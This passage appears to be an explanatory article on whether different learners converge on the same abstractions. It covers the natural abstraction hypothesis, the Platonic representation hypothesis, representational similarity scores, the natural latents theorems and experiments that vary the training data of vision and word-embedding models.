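# Does the convergence of learned abstractions depend on shared data, tasks, resolution and senses?

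## What does it mean to say that different learners converge on the same abstractions?

An abstraction is a summary of a system that keeps the information useful for some prediction or purpose and drops the rest. Maps, job titles and the word "tree" are all abstractions. Several artificial intelligence researchers have proposed that the world favours certain summaries, so people, animals and AI systems that study the same world will tend to end up with the same ones. If so, an advanced AI system would share many human concepts without anyone having installed them, which matters for AI safety. It is much less clear whether this holds for any capable learner, or only for learners that already have certain things in common.

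The usual example is a gas. Four litres of air at room temperature contain about 10^23 molecules, and a full description would list the position and velocity of every one, six numbers per molecule. An engineer who wants to know how hard the air will push on a piston needs only its pressure, volume and temperature, and for a fixed amount of gas any two of these determine the third.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

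The best-known version of the proposal comes from John Wentworth, an independent researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend). *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (Wentworth, 2021) starts from the information about a system that is relevant "far away" from it in space or time. In a box of bouncing balls, a tiny uncertainty about one ball's angle grows with every collision until an observer can't use the starting positions to predict the later ones. The only information that lasts is what the collisions conserve, namely the total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box, which are the quantities behind the ideal gas law. Similarly, one number, a gear's angle of rotation, summarizes everything about the gear that affects the rest of the gearbox.

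Wentworth generalises from such cases to a hypothesis with three components. The first, abstractability, is that for most physical systems, the information relevant far away fits in a summary much smaller than the system. The second, human-compatibility, is that these summaries are the ones people use in everyday thought and language. The third, convergence, is that "a wide variety of cognitive architectures learn and use approximately-the-same summaries".

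Abstractability is a claim about the world, and it could be true even if no two learners ever agreed on anything. The evidence for it is fairly good. Sciences routinely predict complicated systems from a dozen or so variables. Wentworth also ran a small simulation of a random network of linked variables, and found that the statistical relation between two distant regions of 110 variables each had only about 3 to 10 dimensions. The simulation doesn't test human-compatibility, because a random network has no parts that people have names for, or convergence, because no learner was involved.

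Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner, who reviewed Wentworth's work in March 2023, drew this line more sharply. They treat the existence of good summaries as background that hardly anyone contests, and they put the contested part into a separate universality claim, that most cognitive systems learn and use similar abstractions. They then split universality into four pieces:

- Most cognitive systems draw on one fairly small body of information. Different learners might track a gear's speed, its mass or its temperature, but none tracks the thermal motion of one particular atom inside it.
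- The abstractions in that body are roughly discrete. Speed is one and temperature is another, while the countless possible mixtures of the two (speed squared times the cube root of temperature, say) are not.
- A general-purpose learner is able to acquire any of them. Someone who has never seen snow lacks the concept, but picks it up from a few examples on first meeting it.
- Humans and machine-learning systems both belong to the class of learners in question.

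They also treat separately Wentworth's mathematical account of which information qualifies. On this account, it is the information that many parts of a system carry redundantly. For example, you can work out a gear's rotation from any patch of the gear. Wentworth has since developed the account into a theory of natural latents, which are hidden variables that two learners can provably match under stated assumptions.

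The convergence claim depends more on abstractions being discrete than it first seems to. In the discussion under his post, Wentworth accepted that a learner's needs and values affect which abstractions it uses. An alien that watched Earth but cared about nothing on its surface would probably have no concept of trees; "Indifference has a similar effect to lack of data", he wrote. He denied only that values affect which abstractions are available. In his view, a mind either has the tree concept or lacks it, with no continuum of similar concepts in between.

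One commenter doubted this, arguing that a small change in a learner's values, algorithm, training environment or perceptual channels should produce a small change in its concepts. Wentworth answered with a picture of points that fall into six clumps. He said different clustering methods will disagree a little about the edges, but they will find six groups, or three, or two, and nothing in between. That is a fair description of data that already come in clumps, but the commenter was asking whether the parts of the world that matter to people do, and the picture doesn't show that they do.

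### The parallel claim about neural networks

Three years later, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) at MIT made a similar claim about neural networks, apparently from a different starting point. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, they proposed that networks with different training data, objectives and modalities are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces". A representation is the pattern of internal activity, usually a list of numbers, that a network produces for an input. A modality is a kind of input, such as images, text, sound or DNA sequence. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners know the world only by the shadows it throws on a wall. They compare images and sentences to these shadows, and conjecture that large enough networks recover the reality that casts them.

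Huh and colleagues offer three reasons to expect this convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, so broader training leaves fewer options. Larger networks are better able to find the best solution, if there is one. Training also tends to find simple solutions, and this tendency is stronger in larger networks. As evidence, they compared 78 vision networks and found that those able to solve more of 19 image tasks had representations more similar to one another.

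The two hypotheses are closely related, but they could be wrong in different ways. Wentworth's hypothesis is about which information a learner keeps in its concepts. The Platonic hypothesis is about a trend in the geometry of whole representations as networks grow. Researchers can already test this trend with a score, but the result depends a good deal on which score they choose.

### How to measure agreement

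Researchers can't compare two networks number by number, because one may represent each input with 700 numbers and the other with 4,000, and the seventeenth number in one has no counterpart in the other. They instead compare patterns of similarity by checking whether inputs that lie close together in one network also lie close together in the other.

Take five items and two imaginary networks that give each item a single number.

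| Item | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| cat | 0 | 0 |
| dog | 1 | 1 |
| horse | 3 | 7 |
| car | 8 | 8 |
| lorry | 10 | 10 |

The networks differ only about the horse, which lies near the animals in A and near the vehicles in B.

The mutual nearest-neighbour score is the average share of an item's nearest neighbours in one representation that are also its nearest neighbours in the other. With two neighbours per item, the cat's nearest neighbours are the dog and the horse in both networks, and the neighbours of the dog, car and lorry also match. The horse's neighbours are the dog and the cat in A but the car and the lorry in B, so its overlap is zero. Four of the five items match fully, so the score is 0.8. With one neighbour per item, the score falls to 0.6 because the car's closest neighbour also changes.

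Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, uses every pair of items. The researcher shifts each network's numbers so that they average zero, multiplies the numbers for each pair of items to get a table of similarities, and measures how well the two tables line up, on a scale from 0 to 1. When each network represents an item with a single number, CKA equals the squared correlation between the two columns of numbers, which is 0.84 here.

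Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience, where researchers use it to compare brain recordings with computer models. It measures the distance between every pair of items in each network, which gives ten distances per network for five items, and then correlates the two lists. Here the correlation is 0.68.

The same disagreement produces three different scores. The horse appears in four of the ten distances, which lowers RSA, but only one of the five neighbour lists is the horse's. CKA gives most weight to the items at the extremes, the cat and the lorry, and the networks agree perfectly on those. None of the three scores shows where the disagreement lies, so someone who needed the two networks to share the concept of a horse would learn very little from a score of 0.84.

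The scores also need to be compared with chance. Two random lists of two neighbours, drawn from four candidates, overlap by half on average, so the toy example's 0.8 is only 0.3 above chance. Huh and colleagues used ten neighbours among roughly 1,000 items, where chance overlap is only about 0.01. Their best match between a vision network and a language network was 0.16, well above chance but far below the maximum of 1. They left open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference, and researchers still disagree about what such scores mean.

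They chose this score partly because their early attempts with CKA showed only a very weak trend, even among networks of the same modality. They also preferred nearest neighbours because the exact distance between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. The trend grew clearer as they reduced the number of neighbours. So they found that the networks' representations are similar in which things they place closest together, but they have less evidence for the larger claim that the representations share an overall layout of the world.

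### Three strengths of the claim

Suppose that two learners do agree, by whatever measure. How interesting that is depends on how different they were to begin with.

The strongest claim, unconditional convergence, is that any sufficiently capable learner will arrive at the same abstractions, whatever its experience, goals or senses. Taken literally this is false, and Wentworth does not defend it. He gives the example of a tribe on an equatorial island, which will probably never form the concept of snow. When asked about the scope of the hypothesis, he said that it does not cover all intelligent systems, and that he was unsure exactly which ones it does cover. He suspected that the answer involves limited computation and evolution, in a sense of "evolution" broad enough to include the gradual adjustment by which engineers train neural networks. The snow example does not rule out a milder version,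 in which any general learner *could* acquire the same abstractions given the right experience.

At the other extreme, the claim is trivial. Two copies of one network, trained from the same starting values on the same data in the same order, will finish with the same representations, apart from rounding differences. Every similarity score between them will be 1, but we will learn nothing about the world from that agreement.

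Conditional convergence is the view in between, that learners come to share abstractions only if they share certain other things. Data, tasks, resolution and senses are often proposed, and the gas example can illustrate each of them.

- **Data, or environment.** A learner that meets a fixed amount of gas at one constant temperature will find that pressure times volume never changes. It has no reason to form a concept of temperature.
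- **Task.** A learner that must predict whether the gas will poison someone needs its chemical composition, which pressure, volume and temperature leave out.
- **Resolution**, meaning how finely, in space, time or precision, a learner can tell states of the world apart. An instrument that followed single molecules from one collision to the next would register separate impacts on the wall where an ordinary gauge registers a steady pressure.
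- **Senses.** A learner with nothing but a camera gets almost no information from a sealed glass vessel of air.

An experiment meant to vary one of the four conditions often varies another as well, because a sense comes with a resolution and a learner's task affects which data it gathers. Sharing a type of mind doesn't guarantee agreement either. Another commenter under Wentworth's post pointed out that people have nearly identical brains, yet different languages, cultures and academic fields come up with different abstractions. If the list of conditions grows long enough to explain away every such case, the conditional claim becomes nearly trivial, an objection its defenders have to answer.

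In an early exposition of the hypothesis, from December 2021, Callum McDougall already observed that a learner's abstractions depend on what it knows beforehand. He expected AI systems to form human-like abstractions only to the extent that their data and knowledge matched those of people. Wentworth replied that enough data should outweigh a very wide range of starting assumptions, but he agreed that the data themselves matter. On Wentworth's view, convergence depends more on the environment a learner meets than on how the learner is built.

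Huh and colleagues list several limits to their hypothesis. Their mathematical argument holds only when each modality preserves all the information about the underlying events, which real senses do not do. Touch can convey a shape but not its colour, a sentence may fail to capture a solar eclipse, and a picture may fail to convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". They expect convergence only from systems that must do well at many tasks, since a network that predicts protein structures and one that keeps a car in its lane may have little in common. They had also not yet seen as much convergence in some fields, such as robotics.

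Their most awkward caveat is that some of the similarity among networks may come from the people who build them rather than from the world. Researchers often try to imitate human performance, and they favour designs that suit the available hardware.

They also sketched a more careful replacement for the bold hypothesis. Networks would converge fully only if they were large enough and their inputs carried enough information. Otherwise, the network with the poorer input would match the one with the richer input only up to a limit, set by the size of each network and how much information their inputs share. They did not know whether this limit would matter much in practice.

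## What must two learners share before a theorem guarantees matching concepts?

Similarity scores measure how far existing networks agree, but a theorem could show when two learners must agree. Good prediction alone can't guarantee shared concepts, because two models can make exactly the same testable predictions and still work in completely different ways inside, a problem that the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, worked out what else is needed, at least for one kind of case.

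### Alice, Bob and two patches of a bicycle

Two learners, Alice and Bob, each have a probabilistic model of the same two observables, X1 and X2, which are variables that a learner can measure, directly or with instruments. Suppose X1 and X2 are two small patches of a photograph of a bicycle. Each model also contains a latent, a variable that the learner doesn't observe but uses to explain what it does observe. Alice's latent might be the bicycle's colour. Bob's could be almost anything, and Alice can't inspect it. She wants to know whether her latent is a function of his, meaning that anyone who knew the value of his could work out the value of hers.

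Alice and Bob must give the same probability to every combination of values of the observables X1 and X2. They may disagree about everything else.

Each latent also has to mediate between X1 and X2, which means that it accounts for everything the two have to do with each other. Once you know the latent, learning X1 no longer helps you to predict X2. In symbols, with b for a value of Bob's latent:

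P(x1, x2 | b) = P(x1 | b) × P(x2 | b)

When a loaded die is rolled repeatedly, its loading mediates between the rolls. A run of sixes makes another six more likely, but only because it is evidence about the loading, so someone who already knows the exact loading learns nothing about the next roll from the earlier ones. Mediation is a condition on each learner's own model. The observables need not actually be independent given the latent. It is enough for Alice and Bob to model them that way, as one author confirmed in reply to a comment under the online version of *Natural Latents*.

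The remaining condition, redundancy, is that you can work out the latent from either X1 or X2 alone. The colour of the bicycle meets it, because any one of the little patches shows the colour. A latent that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is a natural latent.

The temperature of a gas comes close. In a sealed container at equilibrium, you can estimate the temperature very precisely by measuring any reasonably large chunk of the gas. Once you know the temperature, you learn next to nothing about one chunk from the motions of the molecules in a distant one.

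### The two theorems

Theorem 1 is that a mediator determines a redundant latent. If a latent B mediates between X1 and X2, and you can work out a latent A from each of them alone, then A is a function of B. Wentworth and Lorell picture B as the only route for information between X1 and X2. Both contain the information about A, so it must have come through B.

Once you fix the value of B, X1 and X2 are independent, so anything you calculate from X1 is independent of anything you calculate from X2. But you can calculate A from either one, so A must be independent of itself. Only a constant is independent of itself, so fixing B also fixes A.

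The result also holds approximately, with errors measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin flip. The mediation error is the information that X1 and X2 still share once you know B. Each redundancy error is the uncertainty that remains about A after you see one of the observables. The uncertainty about A, given B, is at most the mediation error plus the two redundancy errors.

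A natural latent is therefore the smallest mediator, because every other mediator contains all of its information. It is also the largest redundant latent. If Alice's and Bob's latents are both natural, each is a function of the other, so they differ only in how they label the same values.

Theorem 2 assumes that Alice and Bob agree on the observables and that both their latents mediate. Alice's latent is then guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whichever mediating latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural. The "if" half is Theorem 1. For the "only if" half, Bob could use X1 itself as his latent, since someone who already knows X1 can learn nothing more from it about X2. The guarantee must cover this case, so Alice's latent must be a function of X1. By the same argument it must also be a function of X2, and these two requirements together are the redundancy condition.

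A commenter under *Natural Latents* pointed out that the proof needs Alice's own latent to mediate. Otherwise she could use a constant latent, which is a function of any latent Bob might use but is useless as a concept.

Even if Alice's latent can be computed from Bob's, they also may not share a concept. Bob's latent might be a list of the positions and velocities of every molecule in one chunk of gas. Alice's temperature is a function of that list, so her guarantee holds, but Bob may have no concept of temperature. To get from the theorem to the natural abstraction hypothesis, we need a reason for Bob to prefer something more compact. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that a learner that must make its predictions through a narrow channel will tend to keep the smallest mediator, and that a learner with unreliable inputs will tend to track whatever is redundant. A natural latent is both a mediator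 and redundant. Their argument is plausible, but they offer it as an intuition, not a proof.

### A coin flipped 2,000 times

In Wentworth and Lorell's numerical example, Carol has a coin of unknown bias and considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times (X1) and takes the median, which amounts to noting whether heads or tails came up more often. She then does the same with another 1,000 flips (X2). The coin's bias mediates exactly between X1 and X2. The median is approximately redundant, because both batches will give the same median unless the coin is close to fair.

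From 1,000 flips, Carol can estimate the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is in serious doubt only when the bias is within 0.03 of one half. That happens about 6% of the time, and the uncertainty is then roughly 1 bit, which makes 0.06 bits on average. The exact redundancy error is 0.058 bits. The mediation error is zero, so by Theorem 1, someone who knows the bias has at most twice 0.058, or about 0.12, bits of uncertainty about the median. Carol calculated the median from the first batch, so the redundancy error for that batch is zero, and keeping the two redundancy errors separate halves the bound.

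So the median is almost a function of the bias. The reverse is not true, since the median shows which side of one half the bias is on but not how far away it is. For the same reason, the median is not a natural latent. Even if you already knew that the median was heads, seeing 900 heads in the first batch would lead you to expect about 900 in the second.

### How often is there a natural latent to find?

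Theorem 2 does not help Alice if her observables have no natural latent, and many pairs of variables have none. Wentworth and Lorell show that two variables X1 and X2 have an exact natural latent only when some function of X1 always equals some function of X2, and X1 and X2 are independent given the value of that function.

A little noise breaks this. Suppose that the bicycle is either red or blue and that each patch shows the wrong colour 1% of the time, independently of the other. Every combination of readings is now possible, so a function of one reading always equals a function of the other only if both functions are constant. The July 2026 post *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* has a similar set-up, in which Alice and Bob watch one room through cameras in opposite corners, and the exact version again fails with 1% noise.

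A companion post, *Two classical answers to what do two variables share*, connects the problem to two older measures from information theory. Wyner's common information is the least that a latent must contain to mediate perfectly between two variables. Gács–Körner common information is the most that a latent can contain while staying perfectly redundant. An exact natural latent exists only when the two measures are equal, which they aren't for most pairs of variables.

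In practice, the theory depends on approximate natural latents. The noisy bicycle has a good one, because its true colour mediates exactly and seeing one patch leaves only 0.08 of the original 1 bit of uncertainty about that colour. The quality of the approximation also depends on how a learner groups the data. Treating 1,000 rolls of a die as 1,000 separate observables gives a poor proven error bound, because the bound grows with the number of observables. It is much tighter if the rolls are grouped into two halves of 500.

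Redundancy is itself a strict condition, because a learner must be able to determine the latent from each part, and many everyday concepts don't meet it. One commenter on this work gave the example of a cold room, where the temperature affects both whether your mirror is foggy and whether you have goose pimples. Once you know the temperature, the state of the mirror gives no further information about your skin, or vice versa. Once you have seen the mirror, your skin adds almost no information about the temperature, but you still don't know what the temperature is. A latent like this is a "stochastic" natural latent, and the useful question is whether there is always a strict one close to it (here, roughly whether the room is at a temperature that fogs the mirror).

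Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, announced a proof that a strict latent exists whenever a loose one does. Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen, in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, describe finding a fatal flaw in it after about 20 hours of work. They still believed the claim, because in their numerical searches the best strict latent never had more than about 1.82 times the total error of the best loose one. In August 2026, Lorell, in *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic*, published a new proof that he had produced with language models and checked by computer. It guarantees that this factor is at most 1,771. Other people then brought the guarantee below 7, and one found a case where the factor exceeds 2. So the strict definition excludes less than it appears to, if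 the loose latent's errors are small.

### What Alice and Bob have in common before they start

The theorems require Alice and Bob to share two things: their predictions about the same variables, and their division of the world into parts.

Sharing predictions depends on the learners' senses, resolution and data. Alice and Bob can't give the same probabilities to a colour sensor's readings unless both have access to such readings, at the same precision, and have enough experience of what they tend to be. Tasks matter less directly, by affecting which variables a learner tries to predict and explain.

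The requirement that both learners divide the data into the same parts is easier to overlook, though Wentworth and Lorell call it crucial. Take four patches of a photograph, two from a bicycle and two from the wall behind it. Alice puts one bicycle patch and one wall patch in X1, and the other two patches in X2. Her natural latent is the pair of colours, the bicycle's and the wall's. Bob has the same beliefs about all four patches, but he puts both bicycle patches in X1 and both wall patches in X2. If the bicycle's colour has nothing to do with the wall's, his two parts are independent and his natural latent is empty. He needs neither colour to explain how his parts are related, so Alice has no guarantee that she can translate her latent.

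### Three cameras

The theorems also don't cover learners with different senses, because their observables differ. A small example shows how much of the guarantee still holds for them.

A photograph contains two patches of one object. The object is light or dark, red or blue, and hot or cold. These three properties are independent, and each carries 1 bit. Each patch also has its own random speckle. Three learners study both patches with different cameras. The first camera records brightness and hue, the second records only brightness, and the third records brightness and heat.

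The colour learner's natural latent is brightness and hue together, which is 2 bits. You can read both from either patch, and once you know them, only unrelated speckle is left. The grey learner's natural latent is brightness alone, which is 1 bit. The heat learner's also has 2 bits, but they are brightness and heat.

The theorem does apply to brightness, which all three cameras record. The learners agree about the brightness of each patch, and all three latents mediate between the two brightness readings. Brightness is therefore a function of each learner's latent, and only brightness is guaranteed to translate among all three. The table gives the remaining uncertainty, in bits, about one learner's latent given another's.

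| Known latent | Left to learn about colour learner's | Left to learn about grey learner's | Left to learn about heat learner's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour (brightness, hue) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Grey (brightness) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Heat (brightness, heat) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The colour learner's concepts can be translated into the grey learner's, but not the reverse. An object described as "light red" must be light, but one described as "light" could be red or blue. Translation between the colour and heat learners fails in both directions, although their concepts are the same size and half of their content matches.

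Agreement between every pair of learners doesn't guarantee agreement among all of them, either. If the grey camera is replaced with one that records hue and heat, every pair of cameras has one property in common, but no property is common to all three, so nothing is guaranteed to translate across the whole group. This matters for a hypothesis about "a wide variety" of learners, because adding a new kind of learner can shrink the set of concepts that all of them must share but can't enlarge it. A commenter on the 2025 post about stochastic latents suggested extending the theory to learners whose observations partly overlap, by recording which groups of observations are enough to work out each latent, but this was a direction for research and not a theorem.

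So far hue has been independent of brightness. Now suppose that the two match for 90% of objects, so that most light objects are red and most dark ones are blue. Knowing an object's brightness then leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about its hue, so the grey learner's latent carries about 0.53 of the 1 bit of hue. Someone who translated the grey learner's "light" as "light red" would be right nine times out of ten.

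The grey learner still has no concept of hue. It only distinguishes light from dark, which happens to predict hue well. It can't pick out a dark red object, and if it moved to a place where hue and brightness were unrelated, the 0.53 bits would drop to zero without any change in the learner.

A stronger correlation brings the concepts together. If hue matched brightness for 99.9% of objects, brightness alone would leave only about 0.01 bits of hue unexplained. Brightness would then be an approximate natural latent for the colour learner too, which would have little reason to keep two concepts. Learners with different senses can therefore form closely matching concepts if what those senses record is strongly correlated in their environment. This is a toy version of the limit that Huh and colleagues sketched for networks whose inputs carry different information.

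### When the learners' predictions differ

Even learners with identical senses rarely make identical predictions. A chemist today expects an electric current passed through water to produce hydrogen and oxygen, and a chemist in 1700 did not. They disagree about an observable, so the theorem doesn't apply to them, but most people would say both had the concept of water. One participant in an online discussion of natural latents raised this case and concluded that a finished theory will need a looser notion of when two concepts are the same.

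The theorems don't always hold when Alice and Bob agree only approximately on the observables, according to a coauthor's reply to a comment under *Natural Latents*. The commenter had argued that if approximate agreement were enough, and a superintelligent system were only slightly better than people at predicting some part of the world, there would have to be an approximate mapping between its concepts and ours for that part.

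*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* contains the counterexample. X1 is a million-bit message, and X2 is what arrives at the other end of the line. Alice is almost certain that the line works and X2 is a copy of X1, while Bob is almost certain that the line is broken and X2 is noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of 2^-50, or about one in 10^15. Their predictions are only about 50 bits apart in KL divergence, the standard measure, which is tiny next to a million-bit message. But Alice's natural latent is the whole message and Bob's is empty, and both are natural to within about a billionth of a bit. So a small KL divergence between two learners' predictions does not bound the distance between their concepts.

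Several commenters doubted that this is a fault in the theory. One compared it to a short scientific paper with a decisive experiment, which can contain very few bits and still rightly change how its readers divide up the brain. The same commenter thought that realistic agents would keep both hypotheses, each with its own concepts, and weigh them against each other. Also, Alice and Bob completely disagree about whether the line works, and two systems trained on slightly different data may never disagree in that way. These reasonable points suggest that KL divergence is the wrong measure of how similar predictions are, but they don't show which measure is right.

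One partial repair is for Alice and Bob to both use a particular noisy latent, built by redrawing each observable at random from its distribution given the others. They then agree to within about 100 bits on what each value of the latent implies about the message, though not on how often each value occurs. The bound for the general case gets worse as the number of observables grows. *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution* shows that a latent that stays natural under every weighting of a mixture of several distributions is also natural over each of them separately. Learners with different predictions could share such a latent, if one exists.

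*A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* goes further and does without predictive distributions. It redefines natural latents for Solomonoff inductors, idealised learners that explain their data by the shortest computer programs that reproduce them. The data are a set of strings, one for each thing observed. A string mediates if, with a separate snippet of code for each data point, it gives close to the shortest description of the whole set. It is redundant if, with a snippet, it gives close to the shortest description of each data point taken alone. The theorem carries over, so a short program can compute any redundant string from any mediating one. Two learners who find natural latents in the same data can translate between their latents with short programs.

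In the story behind the title, a customer in a foreign bar points to an unfamiliar drink and asks for one of those. The bartender points to a picture of it on the menu to check, then brings a drink that matches what the customer expected. If the bartender had sorted drinks by strength and the customer by colour, the customer might have asked for a blue drink and received an equally strong pink one. They avoid this if both look for a grouping in which the drinks within each group have a natural latent and different groups share no information. Two drinks that share information must then go in the same group, and two that share none must go in different groups. If such a grouping exists, it is the only one, so both will find it.

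This version handles the water example better. The two chemists don't have to expect the same things. If both compress the same records of rain, rivers and kettles, they should arrive at equivalent latents. But today's chemist has to set aside what only he knows, because the proof covers only learners who rely on background knowledge they share. A reviewer added that the post contains no rigorous example of such a latent. The learners are also idealised, since no computer can reliably find the shortest program for arbitrary data.

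The customer and the bartender must also observe all the same drinks, already divided into the same glasses. The paper calls this its "most egregious simplification" of the problem.

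## How much of the observed convergence comes from shared training data?

The customer and the bartender saw all the same drinks, but real learners rarely have identical experience, so it matters how different their data can be before their concepts diverge. The people of North Sentinel Island, in the Bay of Bengal, refuse almost all contact with outsiders and presumably have no concept of a laptop computer. Defenders of the natural abstraction hypothesis don't count this as evidence against it, just as they don't with the islanders who never see snow. It would be evidence against the hypothesis if a Sentinel Islander moved to a city, worked as a programmer, used a laptop ten hours a day and still had no such concept.

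The hypothesis assumes that learners share some exposure, but the amount they share can vary widely. Two learners might have encountered laptops independently, or they might have learned about them from the same few million photographs and web pages, made by similar people for similar reasons. Most of the AI systems that researchers have compared learned from overlapping material of this kind. If their agreement depends on that overlap, it is much weaker evidence that the world favours certain concepts.

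### One network, three kinds of image

The obvious test is to change only the training data. But training large networks is expensive, so researchers often compare networks that others have already trained and released. These differ in design, training objective and data at once, so it is hard to tell which difference mattered. *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024) raises this problem about earlier work on how closely networks resemble the brain, citing a 2024 study by Conwell and colleagues as an example.

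Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, trained their networks from scratch instead. They used DINOv3, a design for image networks that learn without labels. Three copies of its 300-million-parameter version each learned from 10 million images:

- everyday pictures from public Instagram posts, street views and ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs
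- satellite images in which each pixel covers 60 centimetres of ground, so that a person takes up about one pixel
- fluorescence microscope images that pick out parts of cells, such as the nucleus and the mitochondria.

They then compared each network with the human brain, using recordings of people looking at everyday photographs. Eight people had each viewed 10,000 scenes in an fMRI scanner, which shows where in the brain activity occurs. Four people had viewed 22,500 images during magnetoencephalography (MEG), which shows when it occurs. To calculate the main measure, an encoding score, they fitted a linear formula that predicts the brain's response to an image from the network's activity, then correlated its predictions with the real responses to images left out of the fitting. They also checked whether the network's layers, from first to last, line up with the brain's stages of processing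 in space and time.

Training improved all three scores, whichever images the network learned from. Even a network trained only on images of cells became somewhat more brain-like in its response to everyday scenes. Because the cell images and everyday scenes have no objects in common, the network must have learned something more general, such as how to detect edges and textures. Raugel and colleagues conclude that simple statistics shared by very different environments are enough for early visual representations to start forming.

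The network trained on everyday images still did better than the other two on all three measures. Its advantage appeared in most of the brain regions studied, including a region of the prefrontal cortex and V1, the first part of the cortex to process visual input. The V1 result suggests that simple features depend on the kind of training data, as abstract ones do. The amount of data, however, affected simple and abstract features differently. In the largest DINOv3 network, which learned from 1.7 billion everyday images, the match with early visual areas came quickly, while the match with prefrontal areas took far more training.

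These scores are low in absolute terms. Averaged across the brain, the largest network's encoding score rose from 0.03 before training to 0.09 afterwards, although it reached 0.45 at the best-predicted point. All the networks had the same basic design, and a change of images might affect another design differently.

The comparison also favours the network trained on everyday pictures, because the brain recordings come from people looking at everyday pictures, which the satellite network never saw in training. Its lower score may reflect only this lack of experience, in which case it isn't evidence about whether the network would form human-like concepts once it had that experience. A fairer test would also record people's brain activity while they looked at satellite images, preferably including people who interpret such images for a living.

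### Is it human origin or variety that matters?

The three image collections differ in subject, viewpoint, resolution and colour, and probably in variety, which seems to matter a good deal. *Computational models of category-selective brain regions enable high-throughput tests of selectivity* compared versions of ResNet-50, a standard network design, by how well they predicted activity in brain regions that respond most to particular categories, such as faces, bodies or places. The versions trained on broad collections of objects or scenes did better than the version trained only on faces. Few images are more human-centred than faces, so human subject matter alone can't make a network brain-like.

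The amount of training data doesn't explain the convergence either. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize* compared how well two model designs, each trained on four datasets, predicted the responses of neurons. In both designs, training on about 1 million ImageNet pictures gave better predictions than training on 400 million captioned images from the internet or 3.5 billion pictures from Instagram. Learning from captions is a different task from learning from category labels, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data.

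The choice of image categories also affects how closely networks resemble human brains. *An ecologically motivated image dataset for deep learning yields better models* tested ecoset, a dataset whose categories were chosen to reflect their place in human language. After training on ecoset, the last layers of one network predicted up to 12 percentage points more of the explainable variation in people's higher visual cortex, and those of another up to 9 points more. Because ecoset's categories reflect what people care about, we would expect this result if some of the resemblance comes from human interests and not just from the physical world.

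The best evidence on the other side comes from Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*. They broke up the activity of many image networks into hundreds of thousands of dimensions, each a pattern of response across images. Although the networks differed in design, task and training data, they shared a set of dimensions, and the shared dimensions were the ones that best matched human brain activity. Reducing a network to fewer than ten of its most widely shared dimensions had little effect on its similarity to the brain.

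How much this tells us depends on how different the training data were. Object and landscape collections differ, but both contain pictures that people took at ground level of the world they live in. The satellite and cell images differ much more from both. The small number of dimensions also limits what we can conclude. It may mean that vision has a small universal core, or that the comparison with the brain captures only a small part of what a network represents.

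*Brain Decodes Deep Nets* (2024) found that networks with the same architecture but different objectives and data arrange their processing across layers in drastically different ways, yet can get similar brain scores. Networks with similar scores may therefore be organised differently. According to *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models*, earlier studies found that data and objective often matter more than architecture for resemblance to brains and behaviour, but it remained unclear which of these factors drives the agreement among networks.

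### Words from different kinds of text

Earlier research tested the same issue with words. Before today's language models, many systems gave each word an embedding, a fixed list of numbers computed from the words that tend to appear near it. Several groups hoped to translate between languages without a dictionary by matching the overall arrangement of two sets of embeddings, one from each language. This would work if "dog" were related to "cat" and "bone" in English in roughly the same way as "perro" is to "gato" and "hueso" in Spanish.

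*On the Limitations of Unsupervised Bilingual Dictionary Induction* (Søgaard, Ruder and Vulić, 2018) examines when this kind of induction works. It quotes earlier work by Antonio Valerio Miceli Barone, who expected the arrangements of word embeddings in different languages to match if the languages convey "thematically similar information in similar contexts", which is a form of conditional convergence.

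Søgaard and colleagues tested a method that learns a linear mapping from one language's word embeddings onto the other's, until a second program can no longer tell the two apart. It then takes the closest Spanish word as the translation of an English one. When both sets of embeddings were trained on Wikipedia, the method correctly translated 82% of English test words. But Wikipedia's language editions cover many of the same subjects, and they call it a near-parallel corpus.

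They then built embeddings from Wikipedia, European Parliament proceedings and medical documents, cutting each corpus to 1.1 million sentences per language to keep the amounts equal. English and Spanish matched well when both came from the same kind of text, but the score was close to zero when they came from different kinds. When English was paired with Finnish or Hungarian, the results were poor even with the same kind of text.

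The parliamentary and medical embeddings had at least some structure in common, but the method couldn't find it without help. When the researchers gave it words spelled the same in both languages to start from, it did reasonably well on many of the mismatched pairs. Such hints also raised the score for English and Estonian on Wikipedia text from zero to 31%. Søgaard and colleagues report that the unaided search succeeded about one time in ten for Estonian, Finnish and Greek when they changed only the random starting point.

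The score also dropped to zero when the English and Spanish embeddings came from two different algorithms, even though all the text was from Wikipedia. The Spanish embeddings did about as well as the others on a separate test of word similarity, so their quality doesn't explain the drop. A change of learning algorithm can therefore prevent a match as completely as a change of data can. The experiment shows that different text makes two arrangements of words harder to match, but it doesn't measure how much of the underlying agreement is lost.

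These embeddings also give each word a single position whatever the sentence, unlike modern language models. An updated version would train two language models on separate collections of text. A split by source, such as medical text for one model and parliamentary text for the other, would be a much harder test than a random split of a web crawl. Random halves may have no document in common, but they will still have the same kinds of writer, subject and style, so agreement between the models would show only that they didn't need to memorise the same documents.

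### Networks that have learned nothing

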